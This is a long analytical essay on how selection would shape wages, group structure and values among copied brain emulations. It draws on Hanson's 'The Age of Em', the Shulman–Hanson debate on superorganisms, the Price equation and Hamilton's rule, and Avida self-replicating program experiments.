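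Imperfect tests weaken the effect. If a test correlates at 0.5 with performance on the job, people who score 3.1 standard deviations above the mean would on average perform only about 1.5 above it. Firms could correct some of this by trying out each emulation before copying it widely. Selecting for several traits at once also weakens the effect. If two traits are independent and a firm ranks its volunteers by the sum of both, someone who just makes the top ten will on average be only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on each. A firm that wants both unusual talent and an unusual willingness to work for little will have to compromise on both unless it has a very large pool.

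Caplan thinks Hanson has not followed this reasoning far enough. Hanson often argues in his book that emulations would behave in some way because humans typically do. Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why firms copying a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity wouldn't pick the most robot-like people. In another Econlib post he wrote that the entire forecast depends on who gets scanned, and that no simple standard theory covers this. If he is right that firms would pick robot-like people, whom he expects their owners to treat as slaves, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong. Caplan's objection to the details is serious, but he assumes that selection among candidates is, if anything, even stronger than Hanson says.

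Lenders who foresee falling wages would add to the selection. All three lawyers in the example can repay a loan while the wage is $1,000. But a lender who expects the wage to drop to $130 within a year has no reason to make a two-year loan to copies of the lawyer who wants $600. Those copies never come to exist, and the population shifts towards the undemanding lawyer before competition drives anyone out. Hanson also suggests that lenders might refuse an emulation if any other copy in its clan had deliberately defaulted, or might lend only to the clan as a whole. One dishonest copy could then stop a clan from growing, even if a million other members were honest.

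### A model with ordinary parents and children

Hanson took part of his argument from a model of human populations. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) asked which preferences would survive natural selection in a Malthusian economy, where population grows until resources limit it. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, recommended the paper to mailing list readers who wondered whether their descendants would share their preferences.

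The model assumes that preferences can be inherited and that they affect how people work, consume and save. Population size depends on the resources these choices produce. The economy is on a "golden-age" path, a steady state in which population and capital grow at the same constant rate. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that the resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

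People with these preferences also save by what economists call the golden rule, the rate that gives every generation the highest consumption that can be kept up. In the textbook version, let k be capital per person, f(k) the output it yields and n the rate of population growth. Ignoring wear and tear, each generation must set aside nk to equip the newcomers, so consumption per person is

c = f(k) − nk,

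which is highest when the return on an extra unit of capital, f′(k), equals n. If f(k) = √k and n is 5 per cent, the best level of capital is 100, where consumption is 5. With 64 units people consume 4.8 because they produce too little, and with 144 they also consume 4.8 because equipping newcomers takes too much.

The evidence on saving is mixed. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, while saving in Asian countries comes closer. He suggests that other factors, such as risks that affect a whole population at once, might explain the difference. He also describes a result in which harsh environments would select for a stronger taste for work and saving, and so produce sparse populations with a lot of capital per person, whereas Malthusian models usually associate high productivity with dense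 populations.

Hanson concluded that, given enough generations, human values should come to favour the largest sustainable population for any given technology, and the fastest sustainable growth as technology improves. He doubted that ordinary people would develop these values soon, because the few centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations and the world changes faster than such values can evolve. Emulations could reproduce fast enough to keep up with that change.

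Emulations fit the model's assumption about inheritance better than people do, because a copy starts with its source's preferences. They fit its steady state less well, because Hansson and Stuart describe where a population ends up once its environment is full, while Hanson's emulations multiply during a boom, with plenty of raw materials, in an era that could end within two years. The model supports Hanson's view of the direction of change, but it does not establish that the change would get very far in that time.

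### Reluctance, licences, variety and cartels

In the passage Caplan reprinted, Hanson names two assumptions behind the fall in wages: enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

Hanson conceded in 1994 that hardly anyone who would make a productive emulation would now work at subsistence level. But very few would be enough. Suppose one person in a million would accept such a life, one in a thousand would make an excellent contract lawyer, and the two traits are unrelated. Among seven billion people, about seven would have both traits, and one or two would be enough to supply the trade. Among 10,000 volunteers there would almost certainly be none, and wages would stop falling at whatever the least demanding volunteers would accept, which Hanson calls a values limit. The argument about wages therefore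 depends heavily on how many people firms can search. Selection does not require subsistence wages, because at $300 a month the people who will copy themselves for $300 still multiply and those who want $600 do not.

Hanson also expects a few people to offer themselves as "open source" minds, whom anyone may copy and run for the price of the hardware. Everyone else's pay would depend on how much better they were than these free workers.

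Governments might license copying. The bioethicist James Hughes, who had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", argued with him about this in a published email exchange in 2006. Both found the prospect frightening. Hughes wanted redistribution, a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the transition. He worried that selection would eliminate the emulations who might demand minimum wages or unions. Hanson replied that only population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today" could keep wages well above the cost of making emulations, because such controls would have to prevent the vast majority of emulations from ever existing. To avoid selection as well, governments would have to severely limit the number of copies of each individual.

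He was right to separate the two limits. Suppose a government caps the total number of lawyers, which holds the wage at $300 a month, and auctions the licences. A lawyer willing to work for $120 a month, including $100 for hardware, can bid $180 a month for a licence, while one who wants $200 can bid only $100. The less demanding lawyer wins, as she would have without the cap, and most of the higher wage goes to the government. If every scanned person instead had the same fixed quota of copies, no clan could outgrow another, though each clan could still choose which of its members to copy. A minimum wage would stop people from competing on price but not on quality, and Hanson told io9 that a higher minimum would make employers more eager to evade it with hidden copies.

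Strong demand for variety would slow the concentration of work in a few clans. Hanson accepts that a large family of copies would think too much alike for trades that need creativity, but thinks standardised workers might do better in contract law, where a shared reputation helps. His post *Cooperate or specialize* adds that firms and cities would avoid relying too heavily on any one clan, because its members might favour one another and their skills would not suit every job.

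In the replicator equation, this means that a clan's fitness falls as its share of the population rises. If a clan's advantage is 10 per cent when it is rare and shrinks by half a percentage point for each percentage point of the population it gains, its share stops growing at 20 per cent. Several clans could then coexist indefinitely. But clans with different skills may still be alike in other ways. If the cheapest good poet and the cheapest good engineer each come to dominate their trades, they may write and think very differently but share a willingness to live on little.

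Clans could also act together to hold wages up. Coordination within a single clan is likely, and selection might favour it. In the story of the three lawyers, the wage fell to $120 only because each copy of the third lawyer was free to make more. If her clan had decided centrally how many copies to run, it could have kept the wage just under $300, the point at which the second lawyer's copies would come back into the market. Hanson's post *Boost For Being Best* argues that clans unable to coordinate would go out of business because they would never recover the cost of training and marketing their members. Shulman similarly argues that clans that pay for costly improvements to themselves would capture little of the value if they then copied without limit, because they would drive wages down.

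Agreements between different clans would achieve less if they included only the best few. Using the spread of today's wages, Hanson estimates that the best person at a task is about 3 per cent more productive than the second best and 5 per cent more than the third. Even under the fiercest competition, this lead would let the best clan's members take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the top two clans agreed on wages but still competed with the third, members of the best clan could take about 30 extra minutes and members of the second about 10.

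A larger cartel could gain more, but each member would have more reason to cheat. Suppose ten clans each supply 100 lawyers at $200 a month per lawyer, and each lawyer costs $100 a month. Each clan then makes $10,000 a month. A clan that cuts its price to $190 and fills all 1,000 jobs makes $90,000. The others might deter it by threatening to match its price, and ten clans could watch one another fairly easily. But they would also have to keep out every newly scanned person willing to work for less. Even if the cartel lasted, it would not necessarily stop selection. Unless it also fixed the number of copies each clan could run in every trade, a clan that spent its profits on entering new trades would outgrow one that spent them on leisure.

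## Which entities are selected: single copies, clans or larger groups

In the story of the three lawyers, the winning clan would have earned more if each member had given up the chance to make extra copies of herself. Whether such restraint spreads depends on whether single copies or whole clans compete. Among single copies, a lawyer who quietly makes extra copies of herself may soon outnumber those who hold back. But when clans compete with each other, a clan with many such members may lose money and shrink.

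### Six candidates

Biologists have argued for decades about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the confusion to people asking several different questions under one name, including which things are replicators and which are interactors. The table applies these two questions to the entities that might compete in a society of emulations.

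| Candidate | Does it pass on its structure through copies? | Does it succeed or fail as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Yes, if someone saves her current state and starts new copies from it | Yes, when a client hires or dismisses her alone |
| Saved state | Yes, to every copy that starts from it | No, it does nothing until someone runs it |
| Clan | No, it gains members but has no daughter clans | Yes, when a lender or customer treats all its members alike |
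| Team copied together | Yes, including who knows and trusts whom | Yes, when a firm hires or dismisses the whole team |
| Firm | In part, if it opens a branch with the same staff and routines | Yes, it makes a profit or goes bankrupt |
| Idea | Yes, through teaching or inside the minds that hold it | Rarely, because it mostly affects the world through people who act on it |

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains Dawkins's distinction between germ-line and dead-end replicators. A saved state is a germ-line replicator, like the DNA in a chicken's egg, because it could be the ancestor of an endless line of copies. A spur is a dead-end replicator, like the DNA in a chicken's wing, unless someone saves her state before she ends.

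How much of an emulated mind counts as one replicator depends on which parts are copied together. Geneticists have long disagreed about how large a stretch of DNA to treat as a unit, since genes that are nearly always inherited together do not behave as separate replicators. Copying an emulation such as Ruth means copying the whole file, so the whole mind is one replicator. But if experimenters learned to install an alteration from Ruth's clan in other clans, the alteration would be a replicator in its own right and could become common even as Ruth's clan died out.

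An idea can spread when a mind that holds it is copied or when that mind persuades others. Ruth's opinion that spurs deserve a long retirement spreads whenever a firm copies her for her skill. She might also persuade an engineer from another clan, and the opinion could then spread among people who have nothing else in common with her. An idea that spreads by persuasion can become common even if its holders lose work because of it, as long as it gains new holders faster than the old ones lose their jobs.

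A clan has no daughter clans because everyone descended from one scan belongs to it. It can still be an interactor. For example, if a lender refuses every Ruth because one of them defaulted, they all stop multiplying at once. The entity that changes over the generations is usually a lineage, such as the insurance Ruths, whose operator replaces one saved state with the next.

Something can be an interactor without being specially adapted to that role. When dark peppered moths became more common in industrial areas, selection was acting on moths that already existed. The beak shapes of Darwin's finches built up over many generations, and none of their ancestors had them. If a firm tries ten ready-made teams and copies the best one, that team is an interactor, but selection has not yet shaped it for teamwork. After fifty rounds of varying and copying its best team, the firm might have teams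 with working habits that no group of humans ever had.

### Competition inside groups and between them

Selection can favour one kind of member inside every group and still favour the opposite kind overall. The Price equation, which Harris used to study programs that design their successors, has a version that keeps the two levels apart. In the notation of Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, it is

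w̄ × Δḡ = cov(W, G) + average over groups of cov(w, g).

Here g is a member's value for some trait, w is the member's fitness, and G and W are the averages of g and w in the member's group. Δḡ is the change in the trait's average across the population, and w̄ is the population's average fitness. The covariance of W and G measures selection between groups, and the remaining term measures selection within them. This form assumes that copies have the same trait value as their source.

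In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 emulations each. Some members are willing to sacrifice themselves when the group needs it, by ending early or giving their hardware to somebody more useful. In one group 80 per cent are willing, and in the other 20 per cent. A member's fitness is 1 plus the share of its group that is willing, minus 0.3 if that member is willing.

| | Mostly willing group | Mostly unwilling group | Everyone |
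|---|---|---|---|
| Willing members at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a willing member | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.38 on average |
| Fitness of an unwilling member | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
| Willing members after one round | 120 of 156 (76.9%) | 18 of 114 (15.8%) | 138 of 270 (51.1%) |

The share of the willing falls in both groups but rises in the population as a whole. Most of them live in the faster-growing group, so on average they leave more copies than the unwilling do. In the equation, the covariance between groups is 0.063 and the average covariance within them is −0.048. Dividing both by the average fitness, 1.35, gives +0.047 from selection between groups and −0.036 from selection within them, so the overall share of the willing rises by 0.011.

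This rise is temporary if the two groups go on growing separately under the same rule. The willing share of the whole population peaks at 53 per cent after three rounds and is below 50 per cent after six, because the unwilling make up a growing share of the large group. Willingness can keep spreading only if something keeps the groups different from each other.

Selection between groups depends heavily on how new groups form. In models of group selection before 1978, migrants from every group mixed in one pool, and new groups drew their members from it at random. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if each new group's founders instead come from a single old group, the groups stay more different and selection between them can work under a much wider range of conditions. A firm keeps the founders together when it copies a successful team of emulations, but draws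 from the mixed pool when it hires emulations one at a time from the open market.

If a team is copied whole, so that each copy has one of each member, no member can become more common than the others within it. The term for selection within groups is then zero, even if the team's six members come from six clans and differ in how willing they are. An unwilling member can still slow the team down.

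Selective breeding has worked on whole groups of animals. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes an experiment in which Wade selected groups of flour beetles by the number of beetles in each group. After nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the line selected for large groups and 20 in the line selected for small ones. An operator who copies whole teams of emulations would be doing something similar, and could do it much faster.

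A large covariance between groups does not prove that groups matter, because, as Lehtonen points out, anyone can sort a population into arbitrary groups and calculate both terms. Good eyesight helps each animal that has it, so groups with better eyesight do better on average, but good eyesight would spread just as well without groups. If the insurance Ruths multiply only because each of them reads contracts well, the clan's success is the sum of individual successes. The clan itself matters if one Ruth's prospects depend on what the other Ruths are like, for example because clients judge every Ruth by the worst one.

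The philosopher Bourrat argues that selection within groups and selection between groups should often favor the same traits. Skill with contracts, for example, probably helps a Ruth compete with other Ruths and helps her clan compete with other clans. Self-sacrifice is the difficult case because it harms the individual but helps the group.

### Identical copies and Hamilton's rule

Lehtonen also rewrites the two-level equation in terms of costs, benefits and relatedness:

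w̄ × Δḡ / var(g) = (b − c)R − c(1 − R).

In the example, a member gains b = 1 as the willing share of her group goes from none to all, and loses c = 0.3 by being willing herself. Relatedness, R, is the fraction of the total variance in willingness that lies between groups. The variance of the group averages is 0.09 and the variance across all 200 members is 0.25, so R is 0.36. Selection between groups contributes (b − c)R = 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.252, and selection within them contributes −c(1 − R) = −0.3 × 0.64 = −0.192.

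The two terms add up to bR − c, so the trait spreads if

bR > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives even to their own detriment. The example narrowly satisfies the rule, since 0.36 is greater than 0.3.

If every group consists of identical copies, all the variation lies between groups and R is 1. The term for selection within groups disappears because no group contains unwilling members who could benefit from willing ones. Suppose one clan of 100 is entirely willing and another entirely unwilling. Each member of the willing clan has a fitness of 1.7 and each member of the other has a fitness of 1, so the willing share rises from 50 to 63 per cent in one round and keeps rising. Any net gain is enough to favour a sacrifice among identical copies, whereas among full siblings, who have a relatedness of one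 half, the others must gain more than twice what the sacrificing member loses.

Relatedness in this rule, though, means similarity in the trait, not shared ancestry. Copies of one person can come to differ in willingness and pass the difference on. Suppose experience makes 23 per cent of the willing clan unwilling and the same share of the unwilling clan willing. R drops from 1 to about 0.29, and with a cost of 0.3, willingness starts to decline. Starting each day's copies from the same saved state would prevent this.

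In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish three versions of Hamilton's rule. The general version is always true because it defines benefit (b) and cost (c) as whatever the statistics of the population turn out to be. The approximate version assumes weak selection, and the special version makes still more restrictive assumptions. Using the rule to predict anything about emulations would require knowing b and c in advance.

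In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) knew the relatedness, costs and benefits because they set them. They simulated groups of eight small robots that gathered food by pushing it to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 evolving connection strengths, which controlled its movement and whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The experiment covered five levels of relatedness, including groups of eight clones, and five ratios of cost to benefit, with 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

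Sharing became common when relatedness was greater than c/b and stayed rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near one half, but levels varied widely between populations, as expected from random drift. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects, which the original theory did not allow for. The groups of clones are a fair model of copies started from one saved state. But the robots could not learn, remember past meetings or tell one another apart, and an experimenter fixed their costs and benefits in advance, which would not happen with emulations.

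### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman thought that emulations could take this much further than animals do. Members of a superorganism, as he defined it, might sacrifice themselves for various reasons. Some might regard ending as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might be like soldiers who would die for their country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on. He argued that such groups would be so much more productive than ordinary emulations that they would take over an unregulated market.

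Much of the gain comes from copying workers at their best. People work much less well when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when asleep. An operator could save an emulation's state often and start a copy from her most productive moment whenever a short task came up. The copy would end once the task was done. Suppose Ruth checks twelve contracts in her best hour but averages four an hour over the day and night. If the operator restarted her every hour from the start of her best hour, the same machine would check three times as many. For a longer job, a copy could first read the background material, and the operator could save her again once she had learned it. Shulman guessed that the method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour, though it would mean ending enormous numbers of copies.

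He expected even more from mass experiments in training, which copy the best performers and delete the rest. These gains accumulate over generations, whereas copying workers at their peak raises output only once. Deleting the failures frees hardware for the next trial. If the best training methods depend on quirks of one brain, rivals can't simply adopt them, and a superorganism that has run the experiments on its own members will keep its lead.

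The same methods could produce workers whom others can trust. Before copying an emulation widely, the group could put copies of her through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and could monitor her software while she made choices. Members of a superorganism would also agree to be deleted before experience could change their loyalties. These deletions would keep R in Hamilton's rule close to 1.

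Loyal members could also refrain from copying themselves. Patents might protect a costly improvement to an emulation, but pirates could gain more from stealing it than they ever have from stealing software, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software has. Members who share the group's aims would keep their numbers at the most profitable level without legal enforcement.

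Even a fairly selfish founder might start such a group. Shulman imagined someone, A, who cares only about her own future selves and makes two copies, B and C. She cares equally about both, so she is likely to be better off if B and C care equally about each other. She therefore has a reason to train them to do so.

His most extreme example is a war between two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by emulations who each care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For self-concerned emulations, attacking means a 90 per cent chance of death. For the superorganisms, it is no worse than everyday deletions, because they can replace their lost members on new hardware built from the spoils. If their numbers doubled every month, as Hanson guessed the emulation economy might,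 they would recover fully in a little over three months.

Besides willingness, the example requires enough saved states and chip factories to survive the retaliation, because a power with no factories left could not double its numbers. A self-concerned emulation with a safe, recent backup might not regard the attack as her death either, in which case the two populations would behave more alike than Shulman supposed. But his general point does not depend on such an extreme case. A country that banned superorganisms could within months fall behind one that allowed them, and might then drop its ban.

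### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a long post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He found two arguments in the paper. The general one is that coordination brings huge gains and values are easy to share, so evolution should lead to ever larger groups with shared values. The other is that emulations in particular can share values easily and gain a lot by it. He rejected the general argument and thought the one about emulations was much weaker than it looked.

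He argued that shared values do not by themselves produce coordinated action. Suppose a hundred copies of Ruth, all devoted to the firm, start from the same saved state with a hundred contracts to read. If nobody assigns the work, they may all reason alike, pick the same contract and leave the other ninety-nine unread. They need a schedule, and a hundred unrelated lawyers who don't care about the firm could follow one just as well.

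He also doubted that values are a separate part of a mind. He suspected that Shulman pictured them as a small file that a large system could easily store in each of its parts. But if those parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Both species and human organisations fit this pattern, since values are more alike within one brain than across a family, and within a team than across a nation.

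No nation or firm has ever consisted of copies of one person, so the failure of nations and firms to share values is weak evidence about what a clan could do. Animal bodies are a closer comparison, because their cells descend from one founder, cooperate in vast numbers and routinely die for the good of the body. Lehtonen observes that if we count multicellular organisms as groups of cells, group adaptation has evolved fairly often. But a clan's members, unlike cells, would read, argue and change their minds about what the clan is for.

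A group that keeps deleting its members and returning to one template would lose much of its innovation. Emulations who work at different tasks will learn different things, and there may be no way to merge their minds into one that has learned it all. The single Ruth who does best across bookkeeping, insurance and tax law may be worse at each than a Ruth who specialises in it.

This objection is strong against a group with one template but weaker against a group with several. Shulman's procedure allows new snapshots after learning, so a superorganism could keep a tested saved state for each trade and restart each day's workers from the right one. It would have to check that templates for different trades, such as insurance and tax, still shared its aims after years of separate training. Checking the templates would take less work than checking every worker, but it brings back the problem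 of finding differences in values.

Testing emulations for loyalty, and so pushing them further towards total devotion, might also make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. Hanson pointed out that genetic and cultural evolution have long been fitting human minds for loyal teams, and we seem well adapted to them already. If people could become much more loyal without getting worse at anything else, evolution would probably have made them so. A search through thousands of altered or retrained copies would therefore have to find loyalty that evolution missed over a very long time, though evolution could not delete a person and start again from the
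previous day's copy.

His most important objection is that emulations could get most of the gains from property, contracts and trade. The Overcoming Bias post compares emulations to farmers, who have long risked starvation if their land yielded too little and often lost out to others who used resources better. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. The copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. Selection would favour people who peacefully accept such deals, but Hanson thought this would take much less change in human nature than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rights between copies of one person would cost little more.

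Much of the disagreement is about how a superorganism compares with a firm whose copies agree to restarts by contract. Suppose that restarting Ruth at her peak triples her output, and that keeping the group loyal reduces that output by a fifth through lost specialisation and agility. A superorganism would then produce 2.4 times as much as ordinary emulations and should take over. But if the firm's copies accepted the same restarts with no loss of skill, it would produce 3 times as much as ordinary emulations and beat the superorganism. Whether the firm could do this depends on how many copies would keep the agreement when the time came to end, and on what it would cost to make the others comply.

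Contracts are a less convincing substitute when no court has power over both sides. Shulman mentioned war, piracy and political action. Hanson granted that coordination could bring huge gains in war, but replied that it is far from obvious how much value sharing this requires. People with quite different private aims do fight together in armies, though few would accept a 90 per cent death rate to gain a trade advantage.

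Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about how large these groups would become. Shulman expected superorganisms to spread until they made up most of the population, and thought they might then bind one another by treaty, with joint inspection teams, until a single power governed everyone. Hanson replied that if sharing values did benefit emulations more than it benefits us, groups with shared values should be somewhat larger than they are now, but not as large as a civilisation. In an addendum to the Overcoming Bias post, he accepted one natural size for a group, the set of workers copied from one trained emulation. Where intense training is worthwhile, such copies will do all the work in some range of tasks, and they will find it a bit easier to agree. He saw no reason for this to extend much further.

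### What somebody could measure

The example of the hundred Ruths and their contracts proves by logic alone that people with the same values can still fail to coordinate. Most of the other claims are empirical, and no one can measure what they depend on in emulations yet. This includes how far a restarted emulation's output exceeds her daily average, how quickly copies of one person come to want different things, whether training for loyalty reduces flexibility, and how much it costs to enforce a contract against a copy who has changed her mind.

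Shulman cites research on how fatigue and short breaks affect people at work. This supports his view that performance varies a lot, but it doesn't show that a mind restarted from the same good hour ten thousand times would keep producing good work. When a job needs a new idea, the restarted mind may produce the same old one every time. Hanson's claim about loyalty and agility is also empirical, but he infers it from the history of human evolution and offers no test of it.

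Self-copying programs offer evidence on the narrower questions of whether selection alone can produce helpful behaviour among things that copy themselves and what stops cheats from taking over.

### Programs that help copies of themselves

Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, studied this in Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space. Each experiment had 50 trials on a grid of 3,600 cells, and started with identical programs that could only replicate. Each program was 100 instructions long, and each instruction had a 0.75 per cent chance of mutating each time it was copied. Offspring combined parts of two parents. The experimenters added instructions that let a program donate energy to a neighbour. For each donation, the giver lost 5 units and the receiver gained 50.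 Programs with more energy ran faster and so produced more offspring. No program could donate more than 100 times.

When programs could give either to their own parents and offspring or to a random neighbour, they evolved to give to kin nearly 100 times each. In a separate experiment where programs could not choose to help kin, selection worked against giving at random. The experimenters then added an instruction that gave only to neighbours with fewer than 15 differences in their code, which was a more accurate way to find copies of the same genes. Programs evolved to use this instruction about 90 times each and the kin instruction fewer than 10 times.

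A third method, which should have worked better still, uses what biologists call a "green beard" gene, one that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. In the Avida version, a program gave only to neighbours that had made at least one green-beard donation. This failed to replace giving by similarity, because programs that donated once and then stopped received as much as generous ones. When the experimenters raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, giving rose to about that number and no further. Green beards replaced giving by similarity only if the requirement was already at the maximum, or if the mark showed exactly how much its bearer gave.

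If a clan using Shulman's loyalty tests passes everyone who reaches a fixed standard, and later copies can vary, selection will favour copies just loyal enough to pass. A test that measures how loyal each candidate is would work better. Checking that two emulations come from the same recent saved state might work better still, since such copies start out equally loyal. In Avida, giving to kin and to similar programs kept rising without any entry requirement, because a cheat's nearest relatives soon became cheats too, leaving it nobody to exploit.

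Like emulations, Avida programs are copied software that competes for limited room, and their relatives share traits for the same reason that Ruths do. They differ in nearly everything else. Unlike Ruths, they reproduce sexually, vary through random mutation rather than learning or design, and cannot foresee a punishment or sign a contract. It is also unusual for a gift to bring the recipient ten times what the donor loses, though Clune and colleagues found similar results as long as the benefit was at least about three times the loss.

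*Suicidal selection* reports Avida experiments in which self-destruction evolved purely through its benefits to relatives. Each treatment had 30 populations, which ran for about 2,000 generations. The outcome depends on how broadly the programs define kin. If the definition is too broad, programs without the suicide gene receive the benefits. If it is too narrow, a mutant that carries the gene may not count as kin and may fail to spread. A clan of emulated minds would face a similar choice between helping every copy of the same person and helping only the copies made from one recent file. The programs had no wish to go on living, so the experiments don't show whether a person would agree to self-destruct.

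### Programs that stop stealing from strangers

In these experiments, helping behavior spread when enough of the help went to relatives or to others with the same gene for helping. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) asked whether programs could evolve not to take each other's energy even when they met at random and remembered nothing. They began with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and shared a memory with one partner. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy ran faster. The programs had no built-in command for reproduction, so a program could multiply only by evolving code that copied itself over its partner, which takes at least about 11 bytes.

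The experimenters included an instruction that let a program steal energy from its partner, though the thief received only 80 per cent of what it took. In any single meeting, a program gained more energy by stealing, whatever its partner did. Yet the programs that evolved rarely stole, whether they met random partners or only their neighbours on a grid. Thieves drained the energy that both programs needed to run, and often slowed down before they had finished copying themselves. Programs that did not steal built up reserves, ran faster and could overwrite a thief partway through its work.

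Jha and colleagues checked some other explanations. With mutation turned off, thieves who started as 1 per cent of the population still stayed below 20 per cent. They also varied how much a thief took and how much of it was lost. The average share of thieves stayed between 17 and 21 per cent whether stealing wasted three quarters of the energy or only a twentieth, so waste alone could not explain the result.

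Whether programs met only their neighbours or mixed at random mattered more when some places supplied much more energy than others. Populations that mixed at random stayed simple and had little energy, while those that met only neighbours evolved more complex replicators and kept far more energy. Meeting neighbours also helped in a harder task, where programs earned energy by doing sums. If both programs did a joint sum, they got 6 units each, where a unit is one round's basic supply of energy. If both did their own sums, they got 5 each. If one did its own sum while its partner did the joint one, it got 7 and its partner got 2. The programs mostly evolved to do the joint sum, despite the risk of getting only 2.

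In this work, a program counts as cooperative if it does not steal energy, even though it reproduces by overwriting its partner. Nothing in the experiment resembles a copy sacrificing itself for the group, so it is better evidence for Hanson's view that cooperation is possible without shared devotion than for Shulman's superorganisms. Emulations would also have some protection that these programs lacked, since their operators would be unlikely to let strangers rewrite the emulations' memories.

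The closest parallel may be in the timing of reproduction. To find out why cooperation won, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model in which agents always cooperate or always defect. Defectors took over when reproduction depended on the energy agents had after a meeting, but cooperators took over when it depended on the energy they had before the meeting, even though the payoffs and random pairing were the same. An operator who copies whichever emulation has just made the most money is using something like the rule that favoured defectors. Choosing next month's copies before seeing this month's earnings would remove that immediate reward for cheating, but the operator would risk copying an emulation that has just stopped performing well.

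## Which values selection would favour

An operator who copies the emulation that earned the most last month also copies whatever made her willing to work so hard. Over many rounds, such choices would change what emulations want as well as what they can do. Hanson tried to predict this change in his 1994 essay. He expected the lineages with the best long-term return on their spending to outcompete the others, and he asked which desires and fears would raise that return.

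### Hard lives, short lives and children

Hanson expected selection to favour capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Like the cheapest of the three lawyers, someone who finds life worth living even with long hours at bare subsistence will agree to be copied at wages that others refuse. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, adds that emulations would be less likely than humans to resent their creation, because an earlier self had agreed to it. He notes that they still might, as a new copy does at the start of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. But if operators could copy people without asking, disliking a hard life would leave a lineage with fewer copies only if it made the members work worse.

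Selection would change attitudes to death too. Suppose that for $100 a firm can start a copy to chase an unlikely contract. One time in five she wins it and earns $1,000. Otherwise her money runs out and she ends. The gamble returns $200 on average, but many people would refuse it because they dread the likely ending. Others would think that ending not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they lose only what happened after the last copy was made. Hanson expected evolution to favour people with the second attitude. In *The Age of Em*, emulations deciding whether to end a spur ask themselves "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether to die. This attitude doesn't require devotion to a group, since an entirely selfish lineage would also profit from it.

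Oesterheld thinks emulations would probably still want at least one of their copies to survive. They might come to see the clan as the thing that matters morally, much as some people care more about preserving a species than about any single animal in it.

Selection would favour harder work and fewer frills only while they raised long-run output. If an eleventh hour of work adds 8 per cent to today's output but tiredness takes 10 per cent off tomorrow's, a lineage that stops after ten hours will outgrow one that works eleven. *The Age of Em* describes most emulations as working hard for at least half of their waking hours.

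Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change. Early technology probably couldn't build a baby's brain or simulate its development. Even later, children would be a poor investment, because a child would need about twenty years of hardware before starting work, which comes to $24,000 at $100 a month. Children may bring new perspectives, but Hanson expected other adults could usually supply these more cheaply.

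Childhood could still survive because, as *The Age of Em* points out, one emulation can live through a childhood and many copies can benefit from it. If a million copies share the $24,000, each owes 2.4 cents. Selection would then work against people who raise children for love, while a few firms might raise them for profit. Oesterheld worries that firms' choice of whose children to scan might give an advantage to ruthless countries and to the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic themselves.

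### Extrapolating from productive people today

*The Age of Em* goes much further than the essay, predicting in its summary that emulations will be less neurotic, less sexual and less attached to nature than people today, and more extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, honest, optimistic, religious, married and old, among several dozen other traits. Oesterheld collected the book's predictions about values, with the reasons for each, and added some of his own. Few of these predictions depend on selection alone.

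| Prediction | Reason given | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a hard life worth living | People who refuse such lives leave few copies | Selection |
| Accepts the end of short-lived copies | People who refuse to make them lose work | Selection |
| Conscientious, extraverted, calm, married | Productive people today tend to be | Correlation with productivity |
| Less willing to support wars | Most emulations would be at least middle-aged, and people of 50 support war less than the young do | Correlation with age |
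| Values self-control, religion and authority | Farmers and people in poor countries tend to | Effect of low income |
| Cares less about nature | Its destruction would not endanger emulations | Effect of new circumstances |
| Cares more about animals | Emulations would not eat them or test drugs on them | Effect of new circumstances |
| Cares less about the suffering of others | Emulations would rarely suffer themselves | Effect of new circumstances |

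The first two predictions follow from the theory if emulations can refuse to be copied and competition is strong. The correlations are much weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with productivity, and that firms scan people who are five standard deviations above the mean in productivity. If the relationship holds at that extreme, these people would average one standard deviation above the mean in conscientiousness, and about 15 per cent of them would still be less conscientious than the average person.

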